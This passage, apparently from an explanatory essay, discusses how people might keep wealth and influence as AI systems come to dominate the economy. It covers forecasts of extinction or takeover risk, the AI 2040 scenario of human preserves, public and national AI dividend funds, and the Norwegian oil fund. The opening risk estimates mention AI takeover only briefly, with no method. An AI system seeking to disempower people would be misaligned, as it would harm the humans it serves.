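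Assadi puts the risk of something like human extinction or slavery at roughly 5 to 10% if AI systems get property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. He is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI labs. Duvenaud gives a 70 to 80% chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100, though his estimate includes faster kinds of AI takeover. They disagree less about relative disempowerment. Assadi also expects AI systems to own most property eventually, and Duvenaud accepts that people might keep a small income from rents forever.

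### Preserves for people

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) describes a scenario in which people keep nearly all the land. The scenario reflects what the group thinks governments should do, not what it predicts. In it, the US and China delay superintelligence until 2040, and by 2036 the world has three kinds of territory. Robots work in industrial zones with no human residents. New tower complexes called arcologies stand in attractive places near cities and beaches. The other 99% of the world is historic or nature preserve, where Paris and Yosemite look much as they did in 2025.

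*The Conservation Ethic in AI 2040*, a critique of this part of the scenario, examines how the preserves would come about. Protected natural areas now cover about 18% of the world, and governments are struggling to reach 30% by 2030. If people simply moved to the arcologies, buildings would collapse and paths would disappear. If governments negotiated the preserves, someone would have to decide whose neighbourhood became a factory, pay for upkeep, and deal with owners who refused to sell. A market would probably preserve the richest places first.

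One commenter doubts that early superintelligence would need more than 1% of the planet's surface, and thinks the real figure is probably 10 to 10,000 times smaller. That would leave plenty of room for a separate economy, but the effect on farmers would depend on which areas the AI used. One per cent of the earth's surface is about 510 million hectares, an area equal to roughly a third of the world's cropland. Using that much desert or ocean would hardly affect farming.

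Another commenter reads the preserves as ordinary towns where planning rules limit building. Such rules could help a separate economy because they stop neighbours from selling to data centres, so it doesn't depend on every owner turning down a high offer. But arcologies in the scenario go where planning rules won't block them, and a government that can exempt arcologies from those rules can also exempt data centres.

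The preserves would not be a separate economy, because the AI-dominated economy would pay for their residents' comfort. In the AI Futures Project's economic model, world output grows roughly 200-fold during the 2030s, and a Citizen's Dividend raises average wealth by about as much. If the dividend stopped, people in the preserves could feed themselves from their land only if enough of them still knew how to farm.

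### Owning part of the AI-dominated economy

People could own shares in AI firms, directly or through a public fund, instead of withdrawing into a separate economy. Suppose AI firms earn 20% a year and most owners reinvest everything, while one family spends 4% of its holdings each year. After 50 years the family is about 1,700 times as rich, but its share of all holdings has fallen by more than four-fifths. The family is far from poor but has lost most of its relative influence. A family without shares would lack this protection from poverty, so it matters a great deal who owns them at the start.

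Public funds could give shares to people who can't buy them. Small (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says AI Will Soon Cause Widespread Job Loss* that in April 2026 OpenAI proposed a national fund, partly paid for by AI companies, that would give every American a stake in AI-driven growth. A national fund would leave out most of the world. Yelizarova, in *The Missing Institution*, argues for a global dividend to share concentrated AI wealth, which would matter most to countries with few AI firms to tax.

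Norway shows that a public fund can work. Its oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. But Drago and Laine stress that Norway was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil. They cite research finding that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not. A country that wanted to copy Norway would therefore be wise to set up its fund while the government still needed its citizens' work and taxes.

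Kulveit and colleagues warn that if people depend on the state for income, the state gains leverage over them just as they lose theirs over it. A government would have less of this leverage over people who held shares in their own names, though it could still tax or cancel the shares. Shareholders who received dividends without following what the firms did might also have little real control, like a monarch who officially owns a country that ministers run.

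Drago and Laine would rather keep people useful in the AI economy for as long as possible, which is nearly the opposite of withdrawing from it. They want developers to build AI that makes workers more productive instead of replacing them, and eventually AI that serves individual users and gives everyone some control in that economy. This approach would preserve more human influence than withdrawal while it lasted, but Drago and Laine expect AI to eventually outperform even the most talented people. A person who adds nothing to what their AI system does is only its owner, and again has to rely on property rights.

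Owning shares and keeping a separate economy can also support each other. Dividends could pay for the medicines and pump parts that a small group can't make. Shares would gain value as the AI-dominated economy grew, while a farm that people work themselves would yield about the same harvest each year. However, a government can cancel shares by changing a register, but it can take a farm only by removing the people who live there. A family with both could get by for a while if it lost either one.
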